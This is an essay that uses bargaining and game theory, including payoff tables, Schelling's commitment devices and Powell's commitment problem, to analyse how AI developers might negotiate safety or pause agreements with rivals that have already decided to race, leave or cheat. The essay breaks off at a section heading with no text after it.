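# Negotiating safety commitments with a party that has already decided to defect

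## Defection, commitment and the deal both sides could accept

A safety agreement is a bargain in which each party refrains from something dangerous that it could profit from, on the understanding that the others will too. Arms control treaties are a familiar example. Sometimes a party has already decided to stay out, leave, or sign and cheat, although negotiators tend to assume that every party would agree on the right terms. It is then unclear what talks can accomplish. Bargaining theory, the part of game theory that studies how parties reach a deal and divide the gains, has had tools for this problem since the 1950s.

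Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now face a version of this problem. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories argued that competition prevents any laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios called this the classic prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Whether that label is right matters a good deal to a company whose rival has decided to continue no matter what anyone offers.

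Defection here means acting against the restraint set out in an agreement. It covers acts that differ in law and in how others can respond. A holdout refuses to join, so it breaks no promise. A party that leaves under an exit clause also breaks no promise, because the agreement allowed it to leave. A party that signs and then secretly continues the restricted activity breaks its promise and conceals the breach.

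### Two versions of the race

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between restraining their work and racing. The numbers below measure how good each outcome is for them, with A's payoff first. In the prisoner's dilemma version they look like this:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by racing whatever B does. If B shows restraint, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by showing restraint.

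The other version is chicken, which takes its name from the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. Here mutual racing is the worst outcome for everyone, and a developer that restrains alone still salvages something:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A still does better by racing if its rival restrains itself, getting 4 instead of 3, but if the rival is certain to race, A does better by restraining itself, getting 1 instead of 0.

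That flip determines whether committing early helps a developer. When neither developer has committed, chicken has two stable outcomes in which one races and the other restrains, and a third in which each in effect tosses a coin to decide. In the third, each has an expected payoff of 2, and both race one time in four. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes a similar game, in which two people can each claim or cede a valuable object, and argues that shared expectations about who will claim it determine who gets it. If A visibly commits to racing before B chooses, B's best reply is to restrain, and A gets 4.

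The same move gains A nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. B would have raced anyway, both still get 1, and A has thrown away whatever chance there was of reaching 3. (A promise to restrain if, and only if, B does so too works quite differently.)

### What each side gets without a deal

A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if the parties don't make a deal. Negotiation textbooks call the course of action that leads to this payoff the party's BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The bargaining range is the set of deals that give every party at least its disagreement payoff.

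In the prisoner's dilemma both disagreement payoffs are 1, because without a deal both parties race. Mutual restraint gives each party 3, which is well inside the range of deals both could accept. The range also includes unequal deals if the parties can make side payments (money, access or some other benefit in return for restraint). A could give B up to 2 and be no worse off than with no deal, and B could do the same for A, so the range runs from 1 for A and 5 for B to 5 for A and 1 for B. Many of these deals would benefit both parties, but each would rather break the agreement than keep it.

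In chicken, the disagreement payoff depends on what the parties expect of each other. If neither knows what the other will do, it is 2 each. If both expect A to race and B to give way, it is 4 for A and 1 for B, and an offer of plain mutual restraint would leave A worse off than no deal. Sebenius (2016), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, warns against treating the alternative to a deal as independent of the other side. For parties who will go on affecting each other, he recommends asking what would happen after a "no", including how the other side would respond. Rival developers are plainly in that position, so a company cannot work out what it gets without an agreement from its own accounts alone.

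Sometimes no deal is acceptable to both sides. Sebenius notes that no zone of possible agreement exists if either party prefers its alternative to every deal on offer. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory race game whose payoffs show how this can happen. In each round, two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 apiece, and two who both develop safely earn 1. On those payoffs alone, an agreement to be safe would make both of them poorer. But unsafe players also face a risk, which builds up over the race, of forfeiting their winnings. Over the whole race, constant unsafe play earns about 68 before any forfeit for every 59 that constant safe play earns, so mutual safety becomes the better deal once that risk passes roughly 13 per cent. A developer that puts the risk lower than that can reasonably turn down a pause, because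 by its own estimate the pause would leave it worse off.

### Which version fits AI development

If a rival is certain to race, A must choose between racing too and holding back, which probably means losing. Racing gives A a chance of winning, but it may also add danger, because two projects would be hurrying instead of one. Suppose joining the race is worth 1 to A and a catastrophe is worth −20. Then A should hold back if its entry raises the chance of catastrophe by more than five percentage points, and race if it raises it by less. The published models disagree largely because they make different assumptions about the size of that increase.

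*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models a race in which both countries bear a shared cost as soon as either one accelerates, and the cost does not grow if the other accelerates too. Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a careful country has a 25 per cent chance of beating one that accelerates. Against a rival that accelerates, a country can expect 4 minus the shared cost if it is careful and 6 minus the same cost if it accelerates, so accelerating is better however large the cost. The cost affects the choice only against a careful rival, where accelerating gains 2 but incurs the cost. If the cost is below 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2, each country prefers to be careful so long as the other is, and the game becomes a stag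 hunt, named after two hunters who can bring down a stag together but will settle for rabbits if either doubts the other.

The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reaches a similar fork from a simpler set-up, in which the outcome depends on whether the winner's AI is under control. Racing against a rival that has paused stops being worthwhile at a 10 per cent chance of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) likewise calls the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. This corrects the usual account and makes agreement look much more feasible between parties who are still undecided. It helps less when a rival is certain to race, because the best reply in a stag hunt is then to race too.

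Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find conditions under which a state should pause even though its rival keeps racing. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, while one that wins after pausing has none. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, their formulas favour pausing once a catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. Doubling the uncertainty lowers that threshold to about 2.2. When the states are unequal, one side faces something close to a game of chicken. At the lower level of uncertainty, a frontrunner with a 95 per cent chance of winning an even contest pauses however bad a catastrophe would be, while the laggard keeps racing as long as a catastrophe is less than about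 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Subversion".

These results depend on the assumption that a state that pauses can still win. In the evenly matched case with little uncertainty, it beats a racing rival about 18 per cent of the time, and wins safely. That describes a slower, more careful programme better than a moratorium. If the pausing state has no chance of winning, the same formulas make racing the better response to a racing rival, however bad a catastrophe would be.

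*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses payoffs close to those in both tables. Their starting matrix is a prisoner's dilemma, and after they lower the value of mutual racing to reflect catastrophic risk, it has the same numbers used above: 3, 4, 0 and 1. They ask readers to rely on the order of the payoffs and not the numbers, which is sensible for all such tables. They then argue that winning may not bring lasting dominance and cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, so racing is no longer the better choice against a restrained rival. In a footnote they allow that extinction may be worse than an adversary's victory. If it is bad enough to put mutual racing below lone restraint, the game becomes chicken. They decline to say what a state should do if its opponent is certain to race, because they hold that no real opponent is.

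So none of these models yields chicken for both sides, and most recommend racing if the other side is certain to race. The case for chicken depends on a second racer adding a lot of danger, which is an unsettled empirical question. There is cruder evidence of the same uncertainty in *GT-HARMBENCH*, where Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model match 604 strategic AI risks to six standard games. The average risk fitted about three of them. They had asked for generous matching, so the figure proves little by itself, but it is some evidence against the view that the right payoff table is obvious.

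### How giving up options can help

The idea that a bargainer can gain by losing freedom comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" is useless because the seller knows the buyer would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him. He really would walk away at that price, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

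The bet is a commitment device, an advance arrangement that penalizes breaking a promise or makes it impossible. It leaves the buyer worse off in every outcome except the one the buyer wants, and it works only because the seller can see it. The seller then has the final decision and the responsibility for avoiding a breakdown.

Schelling acknowledged that this tactic can fail. The seller might find the third party and pay for the buyer's release from the bet. Both sides might also commit at once, neither knowing that the other has done so, and then there is no sale though both wanted one. In chicken, this is the outcome where each side gets 0. In the book that grew out of this work, *The Strategy of Conflict* (first edition 1960, reissued 1980), he described commitment as a way of gaining the first move in a game where moving first carries an advantage. A prisoner's dilemma has no such advantage,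 so an AI company that is in one gains nothing by committing itself irrevocably just because tough negotiators do.

### Four ways of having decided

"They've already decided to defect" can describe four quite different parties.

1. B prefers defection on present terms. It has bound itself to nothing, and has looked at the offer and found it worse than racing. Better terms could change its answer, and in a stag hunt so could good evidence that A will restrain.
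2. B has decided, and could reverse at a cost. Perhaps it has promised investors a model by spring, or its chief executive has sworn in public never to pause. Schelling treats such a commitment as a penalty of finite size, which holds only if it exceeds what B would gain by giving way. What B would lose by going back is its revocation cost.
3. B cannot reverse. Schelling's picture is the driver who is going too fast to stop. A developer that has already published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, is in the same position, since it cannot recall the copies. A threat against such a party, as he points out, can no longer deter anything. It can only make certain the damage that it threatens.
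4. B would sign and break the agreement in secret. It may be the most agreeable party in the room. Schelling observes that if nobody can detect a breach, nobody can enforce the promise, even with punishment guaranteed.

Strictly, a pre-committed party is one that decided to defect before the talks and would be harmed by changing course or could not do so. The second and third descriptions fit this definition, as does the fourth when B's secret plan is hard to undo. A party that only dislikes the offer does not fit, but it belongs on the list because it can look the same to the other side.

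A can lose by misjudging its rival in either direction. In the prisoner's dilemma, if A gives up on a rival that only disliked the terms, both get 1 when they could have had 3. If A signs and complies while its rival secretly cheats, A gets 0, less than the 1 it would get without an agreement. With those payoffs, A should sign an agreement it cannot check only if it thinks the chance of cheating is below two in three.

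B's words are poor evidence of which kind of party it is. Sebenius distinguishes a tactical "no", a "no" that buys time to change the situation away from the table, and a final "no". A negotiator may phrase all three alike. In chicken, a party that can still turn back does better if A believes it can't, so it has reason to bluff. A secret cheat, however, has reason to seem flexible and sincere. B may not even know how committed it is. Schelling noted that neither side is entirely clear how strong a commitment is. For example, an executive who has sworn never to pause may learn the consequences of breaking that vow only when the board asks for a pause.

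## What a deal can still achieve once one side has decided to defect

Suppose that, in the earlier prisoner's dilemma table, B has publicly committed to racing, with a revocation cost of k. Whether talks can bring B back to cooperating depends equally on k and on what A will do if B refuses.

Suppose A will race unless B returns to mutual restraint. B then gets 1 by sticking to its decision and 3 − k by returning, so it returns without payment when k is at most 2. If k is higher, A can offer a side payment s. B returns if 3 + s − k is at least 1, and A is willing to pay as long as 3 − s is at least the 1 it would get by racing. A will therefore pay up to 2, so a deal exists for any k up to 4. With k = 3, for example, a payment of 1.5 leaves each side with 1.5. When k is above 4, returning destroys more value than mutual restraint creates, so no payment can leave both sides at least as well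 off as racing.

Now suppose A restrains itself regardless, perhaps on principle or to set an example. B gets 4 by racing, so it returns only for a payment of at least 1 + k. A gets 0 if it restrains itself alone, so it might pay as much as 3, which is enough only if k is 2 or less.

| B's revocation cost k | Least A must pay if it will otherwise race | Least A must pay if it restrains regardless |
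|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 1 |
| 1 | nothing | 2 |
| 2 | nothing | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | no deal |
| 4 | 2 | no deal |
| 5 | no deal | no deal |

If A restrains itself unconditionally, B loses its reason to return. A may still have moral grounds for restraint, but as a bargaining move it means A must offer more for B's cooperation and has fewer commitments it can safely undo. In this game, B has little reason to doubt that A would race, since racing is A's better reply anyway. B has more reason to doubt that A will keep restraining itself once B has returned, because A could then get 4 by racing.

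A deal is harder to reach in Chicken. If A gives way, B gets 4 and A gets 1. A would get 0 by racing instead, so B can ignore A's threat to race. A must pay B at least 1 + k but will pay no more than 2, so a deal is possible only if k is 1 or less.

All this assumes that A can see what B is doing. A holdout, or a party leaving under an exit clause, acts openly, so A can make its own choice depend on B's. A party that cheats in secret gets a payoff of 4 because A believes the agreement is in force. Its position is the same as if A had restrained itself unconditionally, except that A doesn't know there is a defection it could offer B something to end, and confessing would increase k.

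### Revocation costs that grow with the concession

If k, the penalty for backing down, is fixed, it is the same for a small retreat as for a complete one. Vincent Crawford made roughly that assumption in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), where bargainers learn their own penalties only after announcing their demands. In *A Bargaining Model Based on the Commitment Tactic* (1996), Abhinay Muthoo assumed instead that both sides know the penalties and that these rise with the size of the concession. For example, a union leader who has demanded 10 per cent loses less face by settling for 9 than for 5. In Muthoo's model, the bargainer whose penalty rises more steeply gets the larger share.

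Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, keeps Muthoo's costs and simplifies what happens after a clash. Two players divide a pie worth 1, and each announces a demand. If the demands add up to more than 1, each player either sticks or accepts what the other's demand leaves over. Accepting costs a player its own rate, k₁ or k₂, times the excess of the two demands over the pie. If both stick, both get nothing. In equilibrium (a pattern of play from which neither player gains by departing alone) the final shares z₁ and z₂ add up to 1 and satisfy

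k₂/(1 + k₁) ≤ z₂/z₁ ≤ (1 + k₂)/k₁.

If both rates are 1, each player's share can be anywhere from one third to two thirds. If player 1's rate rises to 3 and player 2's stays at 1, player 1's share is between three fifths and four fifths. As both rates become very large, the range narrows to a single division proportional to the rates, so a player with three times the other's rate gets three quarters.

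Demanding as much as possible can backfire, because an extreme demand strengthens the other side's commitment. Suppose both rates are 1, so that a player who backs down loses an extra amount equal to its concession. If player 1 demands 0.9, player 2 can demand 0.4, and the two demands exceed the pie by 0.3. Player 2 would end up with 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 by giving in, so it is sure to stick. Player 1 then gets 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 by giving in and nothing by sticking, so it gives in, and player 2 gets 0.4. If player 1 had demanded 0.6, no counter-demand would have forced it to back down. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, finds the same trade-off when the players can make new demands after a failed round.

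This suggests asking a committed developer for less than a complete halt, although a smaller request isn't automatically easier to grant. Suppose B would lose 6 by returning fully to restraint, while mutual restraint would raise the parties' total by only 4, from 2 to 6. If half the restraint brings half the gain and half the loss, the parties gain 2 and B loses 3, so the half measure fails too. If B's loss instead rises with the square of the concession, B loses only 1.5 from half the restraint, which leaves 0.5 to share. The case for modest requests therefore depends on B losing little from the first steps. Postponing a launch by a month may well involve little loss. But for an executive who has sworn never to pause at all, even a short pause may bring most of the loss that a full halt would.

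### When one side is about to grow stronger

A deal can fail even when neither party has any revocation cost, if one of them will soon be strong enough to demand better terms. The political scientist James Fearon described this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that the same mechanism explains several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately. In this problem, two parties share a flow of benefits, and either can use force to lock in a share, but doing so destroys part of the total. Party 1 is weak now but will be stronger later. It would like to offer party 2 generous terms in return for not using force now, but some of those terms fall due after party 1 has become strong, and party 2 can foresee that party 1 will then want to renegotiate.

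Powell's condition for breakdown is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what each party can secure by force from time t onwards. B is the value of the whole flow of benefits, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the parties give the next period relative to this one. If each period's benefits are worth 1, B equals 1/(1 − δ). The left side measures how much party 1's power grows from one period to the next, and the right side is the surplus from avoiding a fight. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the surplus.

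A two-period example shows why. Each period's benefits are worth 100, with no discounting, so B is 200. Fighting destroys a tenth of whatever remains. Party 1 would win a fight with a probability of 20 per cent now and 80 per cent next period. If party 2 fights now, it expects 80 per cent of 180, or 144, and party 1 expects 36. If party 2 waits, party 1 can secure 80 per cent of 90, or 72, in the second period. Party 1 can therefore credibly offer at most 100 now and 28 later, a total of 128. This is less than 144, so party 2 fights. (In the formula, 72 − 36 = 36 is more than 200 − 180 = 20.) Both would have preferred a division of 150 to party 2 and 50 to party 1 over fighting, but party 1 would have to hand over 50 in the second period, when nobody could make it give up more than 28.

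The shift in this example is very large because there is only one later period. When patient parties face an indefinite future, a much smaller shift satisfies Powell's condition. It holds if party 1's chance of winning rises by more than about 11 percentage points when fighting wastes a tenth of the benefits, or by more than 25 points when fighting wastes a fifth.

For AI developers, party 2 might be a company with a narrow lead and party 1 a rival whose much larger data centre opens next year. The rival proposes a pause now and equal terms afterwards. The leader may refuse and use its lead while it lasts, even though it would accept the same pause if the rival could bind itself to the later terms. The defector here is the company about to lose its lead, and the rival gaining on it is the one with reason to keep talks going.

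That is only a tendency. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that Fearon's and Powell's models predict restraint by rising states, but cite Germany and Japan in the Second World War as rising states that fought anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) acknowledges the precedents for preventive war but gives reasons to doubt that a state would start one to stop a rival's AI programme. Policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and a government would hardly attack a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless.

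The form of a side payment also matters in this theory. In a later model of Fearon's, which Powell describes, a state can make a long series of small concessions, each shifting power slightly, without war breaking out. War becomes a risk when a single concession shifts power sharply, as handing over a mountain pass might. Cash is closer to a small concession, but a large block of computing capacity or the weights of a leading model could shift power sharply. A developer that gives a rival either of these may then face a stronger rival with new demands.

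Powell also rejects the idea that an indivisible prize leaves nothing to negotiate. Two states fighting over something they can't divide would both do better with a lottery that gave them the same odds of winning without the destruction, but they have no way to hold the loser to the result. This matters for AI because people often argue that a winner-takes-all race rules out any deal.

Another version of this problem arises within a state. The faction in power may prefer war to a settlement that would be better for the country, because settling lowers its chance of staying in power. Companies can have the same problem. If the chief executive bears the revocation cost and the shareholders receive the side payment, an offer that looks generous may not benefit the person who has to accept it.

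### Preemption in models of the AI race

Agreeing to talk can shift power because it gives the other side a chance to move first. In Powell's model, when fighting wastes a tenth of the benefits, patient states will not reach a deal if striking first rather than second raises the chance of winning by more than about 11 percentage points.

Tan (2026) models the AI race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Whoever first deploys artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do any human cognitive task) pays an investment cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader wins a prize V while the follower gets nothing. If the system is unsafe, both lose D. The leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. The catastrophe term is the same for both, so it cancels when a developer compares leading with following. The developer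 therefore deploys as soon as πV exceeds I, however large D is.

With V = 20, I = 10, D = 100 and an 80 per cent chance of safety, leading is worth −14 and following −20. A developer expects to lose by deploying, but to lose more if its rival deploys instead. Tan calls the range of prizes that produce this result the "suicide region", which here runs from 12.5 to 37.5. A worse catastrophe widens the region: doubling D raises the upper end to 62.5 and doesn't change the lower end. A developer that thinks itself safer than its rival has even more reason to deploy first. If it puts the rival's chance of safety at 70 per cent, the advantage of leading over following grows by 10.

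But if neither developer deploys, both get 0, which is far better than −14 or −20. Tan leaves out this outcome because he assumes the race is already under way and the rival will accelerate. He concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. This conclusion goes beyond his model, which doesn't include a pause as an option. The result is better read as describing how to respond to a rival that is certain to deploy, and even then it applies only if holding back has no effect on the danger. Roussel and colleagues can recommend pausing against a racing rival because a pause lowers the danger in their model, so the catastrophe term doesn't cancel out when pausing is compared with racing.

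One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. With the numbers above, the follower would have to get at least 40 per cent of it for the leader to have reason to wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together. This faces Powell's problem, because the winner would have to pay when nobody could force it to. Tan also proposes collateral posted in advance, which avoids that difficulty.

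*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a situation closer to that of a party already committed to defecting. Two firms advance a technology that may cause a disaster, ending both firms' profits, and each decides when to stop for good. A firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay, and it can't rule out that the rival is a type that never stops. In the paper's numerical example, disaster comes after one unit of time on average if the firms race. Each firm gets 10 if both stop and about 1.2 if both race forever. A firm that stops alone against a rival that never stops gets about 0.7, so a firm certain that it faces such a rival does better by racing.

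A firm may gain by stopping first even if there is only a fairly small chance that its rival will respond. Suppose news of a stop takes two units of time on average. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9 per cent, every equilibrium of the model is a race to disaster. Between roughly 9 and 17 per cent, both immediate stopping and endless racing are stable. Above 17 per cent, a firm gains by stopping first, even if its rival races until it sees the stop. These thresholds are low because the example is so dangerous, and they shouldn't be applied to real companies. Faster news can help or hurt. If each firm puts that chance at about 8 per cent, cutting the average delay below 2.3 units tempts each to wait for proof before stopping, which destroys the joint stop. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56 units.

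*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes a second model in which restraint is reversible because firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the leading firm gets ahead of it. When the danger is low, firms can't sustain an agreement to keep pace with safety research. At intermediate danger, both pacing and racing are equilibria, and at high danger only pacing is. In one intermediate case, a leader slightly ahead gets 0.3448 by continuing to race. If it slows down and its rival never does, it gets 0.3396, about 1.5 per cent less. If the rival starts pacing after catching up, the leader gets about 0.370. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the chance of that response is above about 17 per cent. When the danger is high enough, a leader gains from a brief slowdown even against a rival that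 always races.

So a firm gives up much less by offering restraint it can take back than by offering a permanent stop, but such restraint is vulnerable to secret breaches. Fudenberg and Koh add a period during which a firm's internal models stay hidden, which lets the firm speed up and build a lead before anyone responds. With the same profit figures and a constant disaster rate of 0.9 per unit of time whenever the leader is ahead of safety, pacing survives only if the hidden period is shorter than about 0.6 units, a little over half the average time a race would last before disaster.

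### When the defector cannot turn back

If k exceeds any payment, or B can't reverse, bargaining over its decision is pointless. But B has usually bound itself to only one act and can still decide about others. A developer that has published one model's weights, for example, still has to decide what to do with the next model.

A deal could still impose a narrow ban on something B doesn't need for the race. Suppose both developers are racing and get 1 each, and a ban on some risky use of their models would cost each 0.3 in lost business. Each developer's compliance reduces the danger, which is worth 0.2 to each of them. Neither would comply alone, but if both comply, they get 1.1 each. A developer that breaks the ban while the other complies gains only 0.1, compared with 1 for breaking a pact of full restraint, so a modest penalty is enough to deter that. But the bans that are easiest to agree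 on may forbid things B never meant to do. Such a ban still gives some reassurance, but it shouldn't be counted as a concession.

Notice of exit is harder to get than it looks. In the prisoner's dilemma, if B leaves by surprise, it gets 4 instead of 1 until the others react, while A gets 0 instead of 1. B gains 3 from surprise and A loses only 1, so if B could leave unnoticed, compensating it for giving notice would leave A worse off than being surprised. In that case, B will give notice only if it accepted the duty when it joined or expects others to see it leaving anyway (a very large data centre is hard to hide). In chicken, B gives notice without compensation because it wants A to know in time to give way. A secret cheat will give no notice, and a holdout has nothing to exit from, though it can still announce what it is building and when.

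Developers that won't slow down may still share information about safety, because each is exposed to the other's accidents. In the intermediate example from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety advances at half the speed of racing firms. If shared research raised that to three quarters, the value of racing would rise from about 0.345 to 0.394 for each firm, with neither slowing down. In practice, safety research sometimes makes systems more capable too, so the parties would have to choose carefully what to share.

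A delay is worth asking for when B can postpone an action but can't cancel it. If safety work advances half as fast as capabilities do during a race, a six-month standstill closes the gap that six months of racing opened. Whether A should want the delay also depends on which side grows faster during it. A leader that grants six months to a rival with a new data centre under construction may end up worse off, for the reasons Powell gives.

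Finally, the others can make an agreement without B. The developer in the earlier example, which weighed a gain of 1 from racing against a catastrophe worth −20, would hold back alone only if its entry added more than 5 percentage points of risk. If two such developers agree to hold back together, each gives up 1 and avoids the risk that both would have added, so the agreement benefits both if each entry adds more than 2.5 points. With five developers, the threshold is 1 point. Holding back improves safety only if extra racers add danger, which they don't in Tan's model. Each member would also prefer to race while the others hold back, and the example ignores whatever B gains from having fewer competitors.

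### Talks that are not meant to succeed

B may be negotiating for other reasons entirely. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, pointed out in *How Nations Negotiate* (1964) that governments often negotiate for side effects unrelated to agreement, such as propaganda, intelligence, deception, keeping in contact or influencing third parties. Some of these can also help the sincere side. A may learn a good deal about B's plans even if the talks fail, and a line of contact is useful in an emergency.

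"False Negotiations" (Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv, 2015) uses its title term for talks in which a party aims not to reach an agreement because it gains more from the talking. A holdout waiting for its new data centre to open fits this description, and so does a party that has decided to leave and wants the others to take no action until it goes. The secret cheat does not fit, because it wants an agreement and will sign one, expecting only the others to keep it.

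How much the sincere side loses depends mostly on what it does during the talks. Suppose A holds back as a gesture of good faith and B does not. In the prisoner's dilemma, each round of talks then gives B 4 instead of 1 and A 0 instead of 1. A can still have good reason to hold back for a while. If a deal would last ten rounds and bring A 3 instead of 1 in each, it is worth 20 to A, so another round of restraint makes sense whenever it has more than a 5 per cent chance of producing the deal. If B is negotiating in bad faith, it only has to keep A's estimate of that chance above 5 per cent. After ten fruitless rounds A has lost 10, half of what the deal would have been worth, and a government that expected an agreement may have put off legislation while it waited.

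If A keeps racing while it talks, both get a payoff of 1 and B gains nothing by stalling. But a sincere B, for instance in a stag hunt, may take A's racing as a refusal. A short standstill that binds both sides protects A better than open-ended restraint if A renews it only after seeing that B has complied, and it still gives a sincere B something to reciprocate.

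## Telling a binding commitment from a bluff

In the bargains so far, A knew B's revocation cost and could tell whether a side payment would cover it. Outsiders seldom have that information. Sanktjohanser's *Optimally Stubborn* (2025) gives the example of Theresa May, whose red lines for Brexit included leaving the EU's single market. Going back on them risked severe penalties in Parliament and in her own party, but a leader usually knows more about such penalties than the other negotiators do. A developer has the same difficulty when a rival swears never to pause.

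### How two free parties can end in deadlock

Crawford's 1982 model, in which the cost of backing down is uncertain, was the first rigorous treatment of deadlock between parties that bind themselves at the same time. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, summarises its counterintuitive finding that when a high cost is unlikely, every equilibrium involves some chance of disagreement. Topi Miettinen, in a chapter of the 2022 volume *Bargaining* edited by Karagözoğlu and Hyndman, explains that both sides then make aggressive demands, which clash if neither side backs down. A party that expects its opponent to back down risks little by asking for a lot. If backing down is usually too costly, each side has more reason to ask only for what the other leaves over.

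Tore Ellingsen and Miettinen published a starker model in 2008. An attempt to commit costs a little and succeeds with a fixed probability q, which is less than 1. Suppose two parties are dividing a gain worth 1, q is 0.8, and they would split the gain evenly if neither were bound. Each can stay flexible or try to bind itself to taking everything. Before the small cost of trying, a party can expect:

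| | The other stays flexible | The other tries to bind itself |
|---|---|---|
| Stay flexible | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Try to bind itself | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The 0.18 comes from the 16 per cent of cases in which only this party's attempt succeeds and it gets 1, and the 4 per cent in which both attempts fail and it gets 0.5. In 64 per cent of cases both succeed and neither party gets anything. Trying to commit is still better than staying flexible whatever the other party does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the temptation is to bind oneself.

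The probability of deadlock is q², because deadlock requires both commitment attempts to succeed. It is 0.25 when q is 0.5 and 0.98 when q is 0.99, so a more reliable commitment device makes the outcome worse. Binding oneself to half doesn't help either. A flexible party already gets half if the other side is flexible or bound to half, and it can still accept 0.4 from an opponent bound to 0.6. A party bound to half would have to refuse the 0.4, and it would also have used resources to bind itself.

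It is doubtful how much of this applies to real talks. Dutta points out that the conflict depends on fixing q from outside the model, when the strength of a commitment ought to depend on what the parties have demanded. Dutta's later model includes this dependence, and in it bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once, even though conceding lowers their payoff.

The order of moves matters too. Miettinen describes two papers in which one party sees the other's attempt to commit before making its own. The first mover then asks for less than everything, so that the second has something to lose by counter-committing. With the numbers above, the first can ask for 0.875. The second expects 0.2 whether it stays flexible or tries to grab everything, so it has no reason to try. The first expects 0.8, and no value is lost to deadlock. The second party needs to see exactly what the first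 has demanded, though not whether the attempt succeeded. If it sees the demand only roughly, the original deadlock returns, so a vague vow never to give in is a poor first move.

Many commitments also wear off. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, let commitments lapse at random and found delay where the earlier model had deadlock. The parties begin with incompatible demands and agree once one of the commitments lapses. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the terms are. A promise to investors about a spring launch stops mattering after the spring, whereas publishing model weights is a commitment that does not lapse. The number of parties and the voting rule also matter. Miettinen and Vanberg (2020), in *Commitment and conflict in multilateral bargaining*, found that when everyone must consent and there are enough parties, no efficient set of commitments is stable,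 whereas under any majority rule every equilibrium is efficient. But a majority can overrule only parties that have accepted its authority, which a holdout has not.

### One party that may mean it

So far, both parties have understood what binding oneself involves, and neither has had a reputation. A second line of research studies cases where a party may be bound for reasons of its own, and how much a flexible party can gain by pretending to be bound in the same way.

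*Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) traces this research to a result in Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook. Two parties take turns making offers, with no deadline. Party 2 is certainly flexible. Party 1 probably is too, but there is a small chance that it always demands a share α and never accepts less. Myerson showed that if both are patient, party 1 can expect very nearly α, even when it is in fact flexible and delay hurts it more than it hurts party 2.

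Suppose party 2 starts out 1 per cent sure that party 1 is bound, and thinks a bluffer would give up in any given round with probability one half. After seven rounds in which party 1 doesn't give up, party 2's estimate is 56 per cent, and after ten it is 91 per cent. If party 2 keeps refusing, it must expect a bluffer to give up soon, and each round in which that doesn't happen is evidence that party 1 isn't bluffing. So if party 1 holds out, there is some date by which party 2 will certainly have given in.

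This date must be close to the start. Just before it, party 2 has reason to wait only if party 1 is very likely to back down in the short time left. The same is true in the second half of that time, in the last quarter, and so on. But if party 1 were that likely to back down in each of these periods, a bluffer would almost certainly have done so before the end, and party 2 would have nothing left to wait for. When offers are frequent, party 2 therefore gives in almost immediately.

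### Who gives in first when both may be bound

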